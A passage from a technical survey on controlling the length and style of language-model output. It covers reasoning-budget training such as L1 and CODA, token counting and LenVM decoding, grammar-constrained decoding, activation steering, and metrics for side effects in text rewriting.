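LIFT's word limits and SteerLM's verbosity label control the length of the answer the user reads. A reasoning model also writes a *reasoning trace* before it answers, in which it tries approaches, does calculations and checks them. Each token of the trace becomes input for the tokens after it, so the model can build on intermediate results. Shortening the trace can therefore make the answer wrong, whereas shortening an ordinary answer removes some detail.

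In one example from *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) asked the same model twice for the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, requesting 512 tokens of thinking the first time and 3,600 the second. Both traces reached a step that required adding 104,976 and 186,624. The short trace got 391,600, which is 100,000 too high, and ended with the wrong answer. The long one added correctly and reached the right answer, 540. Words that signal checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in outputs of 4,096 tokens as in outputs of 512.

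### Why traces are long, and when the length helps

Length bias comes from judges who like long answers, but reasoning traces grow because the training reward usually doesn't depend on length. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check, and a correct answer usually earns the same reward after 50 tokens as after 2,000 (*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, 2026). *ExpThink* (2026) followed one model through about 55 steps of training on mathematics. By the end, the model's responses averaged about 6,300 tokens, while the shortest correct solution it had found to each problem averaged about 1,000. That gap overstates the waste, because the shortest of many successful attempts is short partly by luck.

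How much thinking a model needs depends on the problem. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school students. The model solved 9% of the problems with a cap of about 8,000 tokens, 34% with 16,000, 65% with 32,000 and 79% with 64,000. Many of the failures under low caps were traces that ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, so the researchers also tried stopping the trace at 4,096 tokens and making the model answer immediately. It still got only 9% on AIME, but on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, it got 60%, compared with 78% when it had room to finish. Thinking beyond 4,096 tokens therefore helped much less on GPQA than on AIME.

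### A target in every prompt

Asking for less thinking has a weak effect on a model that hasn't been trained on such requests. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that telling Qwen3.5-4B it had a budget of 4,000 tokens shortened its AIME responses only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400.

L1 trains the model to follow the request. Aggarwal and Welleck started with DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They added "Think for *n* tokens" to each problem, drawing the number at random between 100 and 4,000. With *n*\* for the target and *n* for the number of tokens generated, the reward for the first version, L1-Exact, is

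$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\,|n^* - n|.$$

The first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is 0.0003. Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens. A correct answer that takes 1,500 tokens scores 1 − 0.0003 × 500 = 0.85. A correct answer in 400 tokens scores 0.82, slightly less, even though it costs the user less. A wrong answer of exactly 1,000 tokens scores 0. A correct answer scores lower than that only if it misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens, so correctness nearly always matters more than length.

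The training algorithm, GRPO, generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, their scores differ only because of their lengths. The model can therefore learn to follow the length target even from problems that are too easy or too hard to teach it any mathematics.

The second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum, with prompts such as ["Think for maximum 1024 tokens" on Aggarwal and Welleck's project page]. It starts from L1-Exact and trains for another 120 steps with the reward

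$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}]\cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha\,(n^* - n) + \delta,\; 0,\; 1\big),$$

where δ is 0.5 and "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. The L1 paper states α only for the exact version. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025), which follows L1's settings, uses 0.01 for the maximum. At that value, a correct answer earns 1 if it is at least 50 tokens under the limit, 0.5 at the limit, and nothing if it is 50 tokens over. The reward then pays for staying under the limit but not for saving more than 50 tokens.

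### How closely L1 follows the target, and at what cost

Aggarwal and Welleck tested targets of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens. On mathematics, L1-Exact's average length was within about 3% of the target. Responses that were too long or too short offset each other in that average, so the root-mean-square error was higher, at 18%. Another 500 training steps reduced it to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at long targets. The error in average length was larger on other subjects, at 21% for general reasoning and 41% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The MMLU errors were mostly at long targets, probably because such questions need little reasoning.

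The main competing method, S1, enforces a length through *budget forcing*, without training the model to follow one. When the trace reaches the limit, the program makes the model give its final answer, and if the trace is too short, it adds "Wait" so that the model continues. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 solved at least twice as many problems as S1, a lead of 20 to 25 percentage points. L1 has learned to fit its reasoning within the budget, whereas S1 often cuts the reasoning off partway. L1's accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the length, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

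L1 also did well with short traces. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four mathematics benchmarks using about 720 tokens per problem, while the non-reasoning model it descends from averaged 41.0% using 752. L1-Max also scored two points higher than GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, at similar lengths, though L1 had trained specifically on competition mathematics.

The results on AIME show the cost of control more clearly:

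| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, trained with a 24,000-token window | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Same model after more training with a 4,000-token window, no targets | 32.1% | 25.4% |
| L1-Exact | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Max | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

The second row is the fairest baseline, because a shortage of computing power also limited L1's training to 4,000 tokens. Compared with that baseline, length control lowered AIME scores by 3 to 7 points. On average across the four mathematics benchmarks, L1-Exact scored about one point lower and L1-Max matched the baseline. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the smaller gaps amount to about one problem.

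Much of the performance loss relative to the starting model came from training with a shorter context window, before any length targets were introduced. At the starting model's natural length, the experiments don't separate this loss from the loss due to the targets, because the model's traces on hard problems can run far past L1's largest target.

### When the prompt has no target

Every L1 training prompt contained a target length, and the L1 paper reports no test without one. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025), which used L1 for comparison, notes that the model requires an explicit length. L1 therefore lets users set how long it thinks, but the L1 paper doesn't establish how long it thinks by default.

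Zavidnyi and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to the missing test. They trained Qwen3.5-4B with a sentence in every prompt stating a 4,000-token budget, and cut off any attempt that exceeded it. They then tested the model on AIME with and without the sentence, this time allowing up to 64,000 tokens:

| Model | Accuracy and average tokens, budget stated | Accuracy and average tokens, no budget stated |
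|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1%, 23,400 | 76.1%, 27,300 |
| After training | 38.3%, 2,500 | 52.2%, 5,600 |

Leaving out the sentence recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still scored 24 points below its original default. Training under a limit changed the default even though the prompts stated the limit. L1 was trained on many targets instead of one, which may preserve its default better. Zavidnyi and colleagues suggest training across several budgets as future work.

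When the user gives no target length, a developer could add a standard one, as SteerLM does with its labels, but a single number would suit few problems. In *The Halt Vector* (2026), correct answers took about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. L1-Max partly solves this by using fewer tokens on easier problems, sometimes half as many as L1-Exact. *E1* lets the user set a relative level of effort, much like the effort settings in commercial APIs, so the user doesn't have to guess how hard a problem is. *CtrlCoT* (2026) trains two models, one to follow a token budget and one to produce a short trace when there is none.

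### Shorter thinking for everyone

Other methods shorten the default itself and give the user no choice. The simplest subtracts points for length during training. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, compared such a penalty with ordinary training on correctness and with their own method. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, where GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems:

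| Training reward | GSM8K | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 92.5% | 825 | 29.6% | 8,077 | 22.1% | 7,389 |
| Length penalty | 92.5% | 391 | 25.4% | 7,327 | 20.8% | 6,247 |
| CODA | 92.5% | 311 | 29.6% | 8,023 | 22.9% | 7,275 |

The penalty more than halved the tokens on easy problems without reducing accuracy, but it lowered accuracy on AIME. CODA avoids this by estimating difficulty from the model's own success rate over 16 attempts. Long correct answers earn up to 20% less than the usual reward if more than 75% of attempts succeed, and up to 20% more if fewer than 25% do. Wrong answers earn nothing. When Wu and colleagues gave the bonus to wrong answers as well, responses became much longer but no more accurate.

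CODA resembles ALBM, the reward model that uses the prompt to set how much length should count, but it is trained on a better signal. ALBM learns from labellers' preferences, which may reflect a bias towards long answers, while CODA learns from checked answers, which show whether the extra tokens led to the right result. Neither can distinguish a user in a hurry from one who would wait for a better answer.

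Heavier length penalties can reduce accuracy even on easy problems. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) penalized a 1-billion-parameter Llama model 0.005 points per token, about 17 times L1's coefficient. The model's GSM8K answers shrank from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy fell from 53.9% to 35.6%. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that a stronger penalty also reduces accuracy more for the same amount of shortening. Accuracy also depends on where the penalty is applied. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adjusts the penalty for individual steps of the trace, and reduced the average length from 4,676 tokens to 3,486 at the same accuracy.

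Training can shorten a model's default reasoning even without a length penalty. Zavidnyi and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-4B only for correct answers, but they stopped every attempt at about 4,000 tokens, a common way to save money, and scored unfinished attempts as wrong. The trained model beat the original on AIME by 34.8 points with a 4,000-token cap at test time, but scored 30.2 points lower than the original with 64,000 tokens available, because it used only about 5,000 of them on average. The same reversal appeared in all 18 of their main training runs, which covered three families of small models.

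Scores fell less on other tasks. With 64,000 tokens available, the model lost about nine points on both GPQA and a coding benchmark. A version trained with an 8,000-token cap lost only two points on GPQA and one on coding, and its responses were less than half as long as the original model's. Users with those tasks may be better off with the shorter default.

Users with harder problems couldn't recover the lost accuracy by asking for more thinking. The researchers removed the 4,000-token model's answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. It wrote about 2,600 more tokens per AIME problem with no gain in accuracy. The cut-off itself seems to be the cause, since fine-tuning on correct traces that ended naturally within 4,000 tokens did no such harm, though it also brought no gain under tight caps. L1 was also trained with a 4,000-token window, so its users may not be able to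 restore the starting model's accuracy by requesting a higher token target.

### Separate budgets for thinking and answering

L1's length target covers the trace and the answer together. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the ratio between them stayed fairly stable across lengths, and that the shortest responses often contained little more than the final result. A user therefore can't use the target to request long thinking followed by one sentence, or brief thinking followed by a full explanation.

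*Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (2025) sets separate length limits for thinking and for the solution. If the thinking reaches its limit, the program inserts the marker that ends it, and the model can still use the full limit for the solution. This worked better than a single limit or budget forcing.

The lengths of the thinking and the answer still affect each other. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025), limiting thinking to 500 tokens often produced responses of about 2,000 tokens in total, longer than those with a limit of 1,000, because the solutions grew. *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes models that kept correcting themselves in the answer until they ran out of tokens mid-sentence. In a product that hides the trace, a user who turned down the thinking could therefore have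 more to read.

A gentler method steers the reasoning trace towards its budget as the model writes. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) kept at least 75% of traces within budget this way on a set of 500 mathematics problems, without a hard cut-off. A model that finishes its reasoning in the trace should carry less of it over into the answer.

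## Control without retraining: prompts, counting, grammars and activation steering

A developer can avoid damaging the model's default behavior by leaving its weights alone and applying the control through the prompt, the program that picks the next token, or the network's internal calculations. When the control is off, the model answers exactly as before, so it can't lose accuracy the way Zavidnyi and colleagues' models did after training under a limit. Users who turn it on may wait longer, pay for more tokens, or get a worse answer than the model could have given at that length.

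### Why models miscount

A model writes one token at a time and has no counter. To stop at 300 words, it has to estimate how much it has written and how much it still needs to say. The paper *Ruler* (2024) gives two reasons why models miss length targets. Tokens are often pieces of words, so the number of tokens a model has written doesn't equal the number of words. Ordinary training on next-token prediction also doesn't reward a model for controlling its length.

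*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* tested counting directly. Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote summaries of roughly 100 to 400 tokens, and the researchers asked each model how long its summaries were. The estimates got worse as the summaries got longer. Length control was also worse where counting was worse. Llama 3.1 8B counted words much better than tokens, and when it summarised government reports to a set length, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens.

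In *BELLMAN*, Reddy, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft also found that Llama, Gemma and GPT models follow word limits better than token limits. One exception was Qwen3-8B, which missed its word targets by 61 words and its token targets by 52 tokens.

### How close current models get

LIFEBench is a benchmark that asks for answers of a set length in English and Chinese, on tasks such as summarising documents and writing stories. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, changed its unit from words or characters to tokens and set targets between 32 and 1,024. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 100. With an exact target, an answer 20% too long scores 67 and one 20% too short scores 37. The deviation in the table is the average miss as a share of the target:

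| Model | Deviation, exact target | Score, exact target | Score, maximum | Score, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 35.5 | 77.9 | 98.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 135% | 37.4 | 65.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-5.4, thinking | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 | 98.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 105% | 34.1 | 62.9 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 124% | 51.3 | 69.3 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 35.5 | 51.5 | 100.0 |
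| Claude Opus 4.6, thinking | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 123% | 40.3 | 57.3 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 71% | 30.9 | 98.5 | 89.1 |

An answer can't fall short by more than 100%, so the averages above 100% must come from answers far over the target. The other columns are consistent with this: the closed models nearly always reached a minimum but often exceeded a maximum. Thinking raised both the score and the deviation for both Claude models. It seems to have brought more answers close to the target while making some overshoots larger.

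The models probably miss token targets by more than they would miss the limits people usually type. In *Plan-and-Write*, Amazon researchers Akinfaderin, Subramanian and Sehwag (2025) asked for summaries with target lengths from 20 to 5,000 words. Given a plain request, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is older than most models in the table, missed the target by about 14% on average. In Reddy and colleagues' tests with targets of 100 to 1,000 words, GPT-4o came closest, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family. Both tests covered only summaries and neither used the newest models, so they don't show how closely current models follow word limits in general.

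When asked for very long answers, models make the opposite error and write too little. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for stories of 100 chapters, or about 20,000 words. GPT-4o mini averaged 959 words in seven chapters, and its length varied widely over five attempts at the same prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 176 words in two chapters almost every time, so its output was stable but nearly useless. Both models date from 2024.

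The remedy adjusts token probabilities during generation to suppress tokens linked to known failures. It increased the base model's average output length by 148% and reduced the variation in length by 69%.

### Giving the model a running count

The simplest way to give a model a running word count is to have it write the count out. Akinfaderin and colleagues prompted models to draft a summary with a number beside every word, then rewrite the same words as a paragraph, which is all the user sees. This reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average deviation from the requested length to 8.8%, and prompts of this kind beat plain requests on four of six models. However, all the summaries were of one document, Amazon's 2023 letter to shareholders. The model also has to write everything twice and add the numbers, so the developer pays for more than double the output. The extra cost hardly matters for a 20-word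 summary, but it does for a 5,000-word one.

Counting tokens this way is harder because token boundaries aren't visible to the model. On the token version of LIFEBench, Qwen2.5 7B had a deviation of 141% with CAPEL, a similar prompt that adds countdown markers to the answer. That was about twice its deviation with a plain request.

An outside program can do the counting instead. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* pauses the model at the end of each sentence, inserts the number of words or tokens used so far, and lets it continue. The prompt explains what the number means. These are the results for summaries of government reports with word targets from 100 to 400, where DeepSeek-V3 judged the quality:

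| Model | Average miss, plain request | Average miss, with count | Within 10 words, plain request | Within 10 words, with count | Quality, plain request | Quality, with count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 71 words | 32 words | 8% | 39% | 4.95 | 4.84 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61 words | 21 words | 6% | 48% | 4.95 | 4.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 words | 16 words | 14% | 43% | 4.81 | 4.72 |

The count more than halved most of the misses and slightly lowered quality. It helps only if the model can use the information. With token targets, Qwen3-4B's average miss rose from 58 to 61 tokens, and its quality score fell from 4.94 to 4.64.

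Where the count appears also affects quality. An earlier method, Markergen, inserts counts inside sentences. In the researchers' own version, Llama 3.1 8B's quality score with token targets fell from 4.78 to 3.11, apparently because the counts interrupted the prose and errors carried over from one stage to the next.

Tracking the length of its output isn't enough for a model to finish well, so the researchers turned to fine-tuning for general questions. Fine-tuning removes the guarantee that the model's default behavior will stay the same.

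### Predicting how much is left

The Length Value Model (LenVM) is a second, smaller network that reads the unfinished answer and predicts how many more tokens the main model will write, whereas a running count only tracks the tokens written so far. LenVM is trained on complete answers written by a model. A program can count the tokens that remain at every position in such an answer, so nobody has to label the data. The main model's weights stay fixed.

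Lengths range from a few tokens to tens of thousands, which makes the raw number hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues therefore convert the number of remaining tokens, *n*, into a value between −1 and 0:

$$V = -(1-\gamma^{\,n})$$

With γ set to 0.997, as it is for the Qwen2.5 models, the value is about −0.26 when 100 tokens remain, −0.78 when 500 remain and −0.95 when 1,000 remain. A given difference in remaining length therefore changes the value more when few tokens remain than when many do.

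To hit an exact length, the main model first proposes its 15 most likely next tokens. LenVM predicts the value that would follow each one, and the program picks the token whose predicted value is closest to the value for the number of tokens left. For example, 200 tokens left corresponds to a value of −0.45. If "However" would lead to −0.60 and "Finally" to −0.47, the program picks "Finally".

On the token version of LIFEBench, LenVM raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for exact targets from 30.9 to 64.8 and reduced its length deviation from 71% to 44%. The new score is higher than that of any closed model in the table, although the closed models were given only a sentence in the prompt to control length.

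Several rounds of revision give better control over length. In one such method, LCG, the model writes an answer, is given the difference between its length and the target, and tries again. A rule favours revisions that fit the target without losing quality. After eight calls to the model, the deviation from the target length was 14%. Using LenVM inside each call reduced it to 6%.

Running LenVM at every step made generation 4.55 times slower. Skipping the steps at which the main model was already fairly certain of its next token reduced the slowdown to 1.9 times. The text may also get worse in ways that the LIFEBench results don't measure. Once a token is among the 15 candidates, the main model's probability for it no longer affects the choice, so an awkward word can be chosen because it leads to the right length.

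A gentler version keeps the main model's preferences and tilts them towards shorter answers:

$$p'(y_i) \propto p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})\; e^{\kappa V(y_i)}$$

At κ = 0 this is the default, and a larger κ favours tokens that lead to an earlier end. (The paper writes the strength as a negative number, which under its own definition of *V* would lengthen answers.)

This version allows a direct comparison with retraining. On AIME 2025, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 60.0% of problems using an average of 6,595 tokens. ART, a version that other researchers had trained with a length penalty, solved 51.3% using 5,599 tokens. The original model with LenVM solved 54.2% using 5,611. The lead over ART is about one problem in thirty, so it may not be meaningful. The difference is larger for people who never asked for shorter reasoning. With LenVM off, the original model still solves 60.0% of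 problems, compared with 51.3% for ART.

### Why a token cap cuts answers off

A cap such as `max_tokens` is the only length control that always enforces its limit, but it doesn't help the model plan a shorter answer. Unless the prompt also mentions the cap, the model's token probabilities don't change, so the output is the first part of the answer it would have written without the cap. If the conclusion would have come at token 250, a cap of 200 removes it.

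Zhang and colleagues compared a hard cap with LenVM on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When answers averaged about 200 tokens, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model solved about 6% of the problems under the hard cap and 63% with LenVM. The 6% is low partly because the scoring counted every truncated answer as wrong, though half a calculation is not much more useful to a user than a wrong answer.

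Telling the model about the cap recovers most of the loss. With the instruction "Solve the problem within B tokens", where B was the actual cap, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 81.0% of GSM8K problems using 198 tokens on average. LenVM solved 86.3% using 192. The gap was wider on MATH500, a harder set, where the instruction reached 39.7% and LenVM 47.5%. These figures support the 2025 *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI says it wants the model to know its cap.

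The researchers also tried to shorten answers by raising the probability of the token that ends them. At about 306 tokens on MATH500, this solved 28.6% of problems, compared with 45.6% for LenVM. It encourages the model to stop sooner without guiding it towards a shorter solution.

### Asking for a concise answer

Most people who want a shorter answer will probably just ask for one. Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026), in *BenchOverflow*, tested what such a request does to ordinary questions. They took 100 prompts from OpenAssistant and added a reminder to be concise and precise "without unnecessary elaboration". A language model then judged whether each response answered the question fully, partially or not at all. In the table, the figure before each arrow is without the reminder and the figure after it is with the reminder:

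| Model | Full answers | Partial answers | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.2% → 94.2% | 4.2% → 4.2% | 1,933 → 1,365 |
| Claude Sonnet | 90.2% → 76.8% | 9.5% → 22.8% | 310 → 112 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.2% → 54.8% | 6.5% → 44.0% | 647 → 51 |
| Qwen3 8B | 85.8% → 45.5% | 13.8% → 52.2% | 1,301 → 152 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78.2% → 32.8% | 19.3% → 64.0% | 950 → 70 |

Eight of the nine models gave fewer full answers with the reminder, and most of the answers that were no longer full were partial instead. The reminder asked the models to leave out only what was unnecessary, but many of them also left out things the question required. GPT-5 avoided this, though its shortened answers were still longer on average than any other model's answers without the reminder.

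The judge may have favoured longer answers, as language models often do. Feiglin and colleagues report high agreement between the judge and people who checked 100 of its verdicts, so length bias is unlikely to explain drops of 40 points.

Reddy and colleagues found "concise" too crude for a different reason: it doesn't let the developer choose how much to shorten. Their system needs small reductions because it shortens answers when a company's servers are overloaded. It predicts how long the normal answer would be, subtracts 5% to 20%, and adds an instruction to write "in exactly N words". For example, if it predicts a 400-word summary and applies a 10% reduction, it asks for 360 words.

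In the test, Gemma 3 27B summarized research papers. The median similarity to the normal summaries was 87% while the system was shortening answers and 88% while it was idle (two runs of the same prompt never match perfectly), so the quality loss was small for this task. But users' default answers get shorter whenever the servers are busy, even though they haven't asked for shorter ones. An operator can therefore change the default through the prompt without changing the weights.

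### Enforcing a format with a grammar

A prompt can ask for JSON, a standard text format for passing data between programs, but a model may add a friendly sentence before it or forget a bracket. Either can crash the program that reads the output. *Grammar-constrained decoding* prevents such errors. The developer supplies a schema that defines valid output. Before each step, the program works out which tokens could come next without breaking the schema, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and rescales the rest:

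$$p_m(y_i) = \frac{m(y_i)\; p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\sum_{y'} m(y')\; p(y' \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

The mask *m* is 1 for a token that the schema allows and 0 for any other.

Suppose a shop's website needs an answer like `{"in_stock": true}`. Once the model has written `{"in_stock": `, only `true` or `false` can follow. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%, `true` 30%, `false` 10% and everything else 10%, the mask removes all options except `true` and `false` and rescales their probabilities to 75% and 25%. The most likely output is then `true`, which means the same as "yes" here but is in a format the website can read.

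Now suppose the model lacks the information and gives "unknown" a probability of 80%, `true` 15% and `false` 5%. With the mask, it again outputs `true` 75% of the time. Nothing in the output the website receives distinguishes this guess from the informed answer in the first case. Adding `null` to the schema as a third permitted value would give the model a valid way to indicate that the answer is unknown.

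Masks can also force the model into an unlikely answer, because they check only whether a valid continuation exists, not whether it is likely. For example, a form might ask which country somebody lives in and accept only "New Zealand" or "United States". If the model's most likely answer is "New York", it might begin with "New" 90% of the time and "United" 10% of the time. The mask allows "New", but the only valid next word is then "Zealand", to which the model gives a probability of 1%. The completed answer is therefore "New Zealand" 90% of the time.

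If the program could instead compare complete answers, "New Zealand" would have a weight of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and "United States" a weight of 0.1, so the program would choose the right country about 92% of the time. Listing the permitted countries in the prompt should reduce the problem, because the model would be less likely to start with "New".

Researchers disagree about whether format restrictions also make models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu et al., 2024) compared free text with formats such as JSON. The restrictions lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, and stricter ones generally lowered it more, but accuracy on some classification tasks improved. One cause of the decline was that some JSON outputs put the answer before the reasoning, so the model could not use the reasoning to reach its answer.

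The company .txt, which makes the constrained decoding library Outlines, replied in *Say What You Mean* (2024) that the prompts for the structured condition had been worse than those for free text. When it reran the reasoning tasks on a Llama 3 model with better-matched prompts, the constrained answers were slightly more accurate than the free-text ones. The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its objection is fair, because an experiment that changes the prompt and the format together can't isolate the format's effect.

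Two papers from 2025 are consistent with the explanation that constrained decoding lowers accuracy when it leaves the model no room to reason. *JSONSchemaBench*, by Geng, Cooper and colleagues, found small gains in accuracy from constrained decoding on similar tasks. *CRANE*, by Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, argued that a grammar which permits only the final answer harms reasoning, and improved accuracy by letting the model reason freely before the constraint took effect. A schema with a free-text `reasoning` field before the `answer` field also gives the model room to reason, though the user pays for the extra tokens, as with any reasoning trace.

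### Steering the model's activations

As a model processes text, each layer represents each token as a list of numbers, its *activations*. Some properties of the writing correspond roughly to directions in the space of possible activations. *Activation steering* changes one of these properties by moving the activations along the corresponding direction while the model is writing. It works on tone or verbosity, which a grammar can't specify.

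To find a direction, a researcher gives the model many questions under two opposite instructions, for example to be brief and to be long-winded. The average difference between the two sets of activations is the steering vector, *v*. During generation, the program adds it to the activations *h*:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength, and at 0 the model behaves as it does by default. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) describes how steering towards two properties at once can interfere with both. In one layer of a small Llama model, the directions for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so they partly opposed each other. If both vectors have length 1, adding the concise one also moves the activations 0.45 units away from expert, and adding both moves them only 0.55 units towards each. Some vectors are also much longer than others and dominate the sum.

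ORBIT rotates the activations instead of adding to them. It takes the part of *h* that lies in the space spanned by the chosen properties and turns it towards the requested direction without changing its length. The rest of *h* stays the same. In a two-dimensional example, suppose the relevant part is (−3, 4) and the requested direction is (1, 0). The −3 means that the token points away from the requested direction, so ORBIT rotates the part to (5, 0), which keeps its length of 5. ORBIT would leave (3, 4) unchanged because it already points partly towards the requested direction. With several properties, those that the token points away from most have the most influence on the new direction.

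One test used three attributes from HelpSteer, the dataset behind SteerLM's verbosity label. Ghasemi and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B Instruct towards more helpful, more coherent and less verbose answers on 500 prompts, and GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 4. MSRS and MAT-STEER are steering methods that need some training:

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
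| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-STEER | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT made the answers less verbose and slightly more coherent, and helpfulness stayed the same to two decimal places. Shorter answers that are just as helpful are a better outcome than most models achieved with the reminder in *BenchOverflow*. Part of the gain in coherence may come from the test's 384-token limit, because a shorter answer is more likely to finish before reaching it.

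Verbosity also changes little, by a fifth of a point on a four-point scale. Stronger steering degrades the output more. When Ghasemi and colleagues made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model more casual and less expert, its casual score rose from 1.5 to 8.2 out of ten and its expert score fell from 7.3 to 1.4, but its coherence also fell, from 95 to 84 out of 100.

ORBIT needs no training, but it needs access to the model's activations, which companies that sell closed models generally don't provide. Their customers can use activation steering only if the company builds it into the product.

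## When changing one property changes others: a test of text rewriting

A user who asks a model to make a text harder to read may also get a more formal one. Most of the tests described so far would miss this because they score only the requested property and perhaps the overall quality. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measured several properties at once to count *side effects*, or changes the user did not ask for. The work, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, grew out of a workshop paper, *Measuring Steerability in Large Language Models*, in which Chang, Wiens and colleagues (2024) had blamed side effects for models' poor steerability.

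They chose rewriting because the source text provides a starting point. An ordinary question has no earlier version of the answer to compare with.

### Four properties and 2,048 requests

A program can calculate all four properties from the text. Chang and colleagues put each one on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers the middle 95% of 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, passages from novels and plot recaps:

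| Property | What the program measures | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | US school grade, from the length of words and sentences | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Balance between parts of speech | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | How many words pass, on average, before repetition pushes the share of distinct words below about 72% | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Number of words | 78 | 1,509 |

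Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

$$\text{grade} = 0.39\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

The formality score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. It is based on the idea that formal writing depends less on context. "She went there", for example, makes sense only to a reader who knows who went and where.

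The test uses 64 source texts with 32 goals each. Every goal shifts three of the four properties, picked at random, by 0.1 to 0.7 and leaves the fourth unchanged. The random choice matters because people often ask for longer, more formal text but rarely for shorter, more formal text, so a test built from chat logs would contain few requests of the second kind.

The prompt describes the goal in words, as a text that is "slightly" more formal if the shift is below 0.2, "much" more formal if it is above 0.5, and "more formal" in between. The standard prompt also includes an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounds unnatural.

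### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

With four properties, every text is a point in a four-dimensional space. Let $z_0$ be the source text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat z$ the model's rewrite. *Steering error* is the distance between the rewrite and the goal:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

This distance is the same for a rewrite that stops short of the goal and one that drifts off to the side by an equal amount. Chang and colleagues therefore split the miss, $e = z^* - \hat z$, into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. With $u$ for a step of length 1 from the source towards the goal, the two measures are

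$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e - (e \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}.$$

*Miscalibration* is how far the rewrite overshoots or falls short, relative to the change the user requested. *Orthogonality* is how far the text moves in directions the user didn't request, relative to the total distance it moves. A perfect rewrite scores 0 on all three measures.

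In an example with only two properties, reading difficulty and formality, the source text is at (0.3, 0.3), which means a reading level of about grade 5.8 and a formality score of 49. The user wants it about four grades harder and no more formal, so the goal is (0.7, 0.3). The model's rewrite is at (0.6, 0.5), which means grade 8.9 and a formality score of about 55.

The rewrite misses the target by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.2 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. Miscalibration is the 0.1 shortfall in difficulty divided by the requested change of 0.4, or 0.25. The text moved √(0.3² + 0.2²), or about 0.36, in total. The 0.2 change in formality was not requested, so orthogonality is 0.2 / 0.36, or about 0.55.

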